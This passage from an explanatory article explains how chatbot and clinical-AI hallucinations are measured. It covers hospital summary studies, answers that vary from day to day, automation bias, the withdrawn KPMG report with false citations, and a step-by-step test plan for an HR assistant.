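The researchers developed the program on 30 summaries, then compared its verdicts with those of physicians on five more, which contained 295 facts. Its verdicts matched theirs on 96.95% of the facts, or all but about nine. If the same error rate held elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. The true rate could also fall outside this range, because the five summaries may not be typical of the other 671.

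The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, so important notes may never have reached the model. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, since hospital notes repeat a great deal and a good summary can leave most of them out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool that selected certain types of note and had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary together, which a long medical history can easily exceed.

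The 11.79% doesn't show how many errors came from missing notes. A model might give a wrong dose because it never received the medication list and guessed, or because it received the list and copied from the wrong line. To separate the two cases, someone would have to compare each flagged fact with the exact notes the tool used. A check against the record will also miss errors in the record itself, such as a wrong allergy that a doctor once entered.

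Asking for causes after the grading is finished works poorly. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses at primary-care clinics in Africa. The researchers later sorted these using the evaluators' comments:

| Type of hallucination | Responses |
|---|---|
| Misidentified drug or wrongly expanded abbreviation | 14 |
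| Contradiction of the clinician's notes | 8 |
| Misinterpreted measurement | 8 |
| Comment too vague to classify | 20 |

The largest group is the one nobody could classify. The categories also mix errors with different causes. One "contradiction" was a statement that the patient had no signs of dehydration, but the notes didn't mention hydration, so the model had filled a gap rather than contradicted the notes. In another case, a model flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The model had read the number correctly but applied a general rule that doesn't hold at that altitude.

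### Answers that change from day to day

A single test can miss errors that appear only some of the time. In the hospital study, clinicians sometimes had the tool generate a summary again, which produced 385 pairs to compare. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. The differences weren't necessarily errors, because a second summary might just include a different true fact, but two doctors reading different versions could form different impressions of the same patient.

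Full Fact looked for such changes by asking its questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team compared each response with a benchmark answer. Many responses were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. However, chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, with one model abandoning a coherent answer altogether.

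Suppose a chatbot answers a question wrongly on one day in seven, at random. A tester who asks once has an 86% chance of missing the problem. Asking on ten days lowers this to 21%, and asking on 70 days makes missing it very unlikely.

An assistant can answer the same question differently because the software picks tokens partly at random, because the search returns different pages, or because the company has updated the model. Repeating the question can show that the answers vary, but not which of these is the cause. If the tester saves the retrieved pages each time and they are identical, the search did not cause the difference.

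Several chatbots also gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. The search might have returned only a page about England, or the model might have dropped a qualification that the page made clear, and again the answer would look the same either way.

In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated the misinformation, both before and after the charity had published its fact checks. Chatbots may have done better on civic questions because voter ID and asylum are long-running subjects with plenty of reliable text, whereas a new rumour may have little written about it except the rumour itself. Before the fact checks came out, the models plausibly made errors because they relied on false sources. Afterwards, the search may also have failed to find the corrections.

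### Why users miss the errors

An invented sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, and a conversational style can make people trust a reply more without affecting whether it is true. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational their chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think this happens because conversation weakens people's usual expectation that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a reply to a user's exact question feels tailored.

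Verification tools made the participants in that experiment more sceptical, but Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they could check them. Some participants always checked and others never did, so a "check sources" button may mostly help people who were already careful. A warm tone also led people to agree with more of the chatbot's wrong answers.

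In the same study, people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. The second source may have exposed mistakes, or people who look for one may be more careful anyway. Two assistants that rely on the same false page can also agree on a wrong answer.

Professional users miss errors too. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more errors in the AI-written ones. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's polished output and overlook its mistakes. An operator who measured only the amount of editing would have concluded that the AI drafts were better.

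In the survey for the hospital preprint, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. That is a large share for a tool whose average summary contained about seven flagged facts.

### The KPMG report

Errors that the first reader misses can end up in sources that other people use. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents, with 45 citations for its case studies. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 had a wrong title, author or other detail but seemed to match a real source. The other 12 were too vague to identify.

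GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it benefits from finding such errors. But the Financial Times confirmed that the claims about organisations were false, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, reports that the bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them. KPMG withdrew the report. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), nobody has confirmed which AI system the writers used or how much of the work it did.

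The investigators also looked at whether the 33 sources they could identify supported the report's claims:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Adding up the investigators' verdicts on each citation shows that only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the 28 garbled ones did. A program that checks only whether references exist would have passed four citations whose sources did not fully support the claims and flagged 11 whose sources did.

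Some of the errors suggest their causes. For a claim about AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the matching source does mention agents, but they are human employees, so this looks like a misreading. Another case study describes a Japanese railway using AI agents to predict disruptions, but the matching source is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. The writer or the model must have added the claim from somewhere else, perhaps because the task was to find examples of agents. Without the prompts and search results, this is a guess.

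The report was online for about eight months. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered it, and GPTZero shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. Those chatbots received KPMG's false case studies as text from a well-known firm, so their answers could be supported by the supplied text and cite it correctly but still be false.

### A test plan

An operator has one big advantage over most of these researchers, which is access to everything the assistant received. Suppose the company with the parental-leave policy wants to test its HR assistant. It could proceed as follows:

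1. **Write the questions and the scoring rules first.** Most questions should come from real employees, in their own words. The company should add some with false premises, some that the policy doesn't answer, and some whose answers have recently changed or differ between offices. It should also write down the correct answers before seeing any output, so that a fluent reply can't influence them.

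2. **Save the whole request.** For each answer, the software should store the prompt, the retrieved passages, the model version and the date. Without these, the testers will know that the assistant gave the wrong notice period but not why.

3. **Repeat some of the questions.** Twenty important questions, asked every day, will show whether the answers are stable. The company should keep running them after launch.

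4. **Have people who know the subject grade the answers.** Someone from HR should check each claim for grounding and accuracy, and check each citation. Graders should also record omissions, wrongly declined questions and how much harm each error could do. Two people should grade some of the same answers independently, because frequent disagreement means that the rules are unclear.

5. **Name the cause while grading.** The grader can use the saved passages and the table below. This takes a minute when the case is fresh, and it avoids a pile of errors that nobody can classify later.

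| What the grader finds | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The right passage exists, but the search missed it | Wrong passage retrieved | The search, or how it splits documents |
| The assistant had the right passage but gave a different answer | Passage misread, or trained knowledge preferred | The prompt or the model |
| No document contains the answer | Gap filled from memory | The instructions for declining |
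| A retrieved passage contains the same mistake | False source believed | The document, or the list of permitted sources |

An error can have two causes. For example, the search may miss the rule on notice periods, and the model may then fill the gap with a typical period. To confirm that the search was at fault, the tester can paste the right passage into the prompt and run the question several more times. To see whether the model relied on its trained knowledge over the supplied text, the tester can ask the question closed-book, with no text supplied. If the same wrong answer comes back, trained knowledge is the more likely explanation, although this isn't proof.

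6. **Test the automatic checker on enough answers.** People should review a random sample of the claims it passes as well as those it flags, taken from many different answers. Suppose the checker flags 12% of all claims. If 80% of the flagged claims in the sample are really errors, and so are 2% of the claims it passed, the true error rate is 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 11.4%. The 2% looks negligible, but it accounts for about 15% of all the errors.

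7. **Test the users too.** In a trial, HR staff could review draft answers that contain a few planted mistakes. The share they catch shows how much protection human review really gives. The company should compare designs by the errors that remain after review, since a short editing time may only mean that people have stopped looking.

8. **Keep sampling after launch.** Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant at a European hospital that went from 28 physicians in a pilot to 1,028 users. The volume of feedback fell even though usage had grown enormously. Few complaints may therefore mean only that people have stopped reporting problems. A random sample of real answers each month, graded by the same rules, doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error first.

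When the company publishes its results, it should give the error rate per claim and per answer, along with the share of questions the assistant declined. It should also list serious errors separately.
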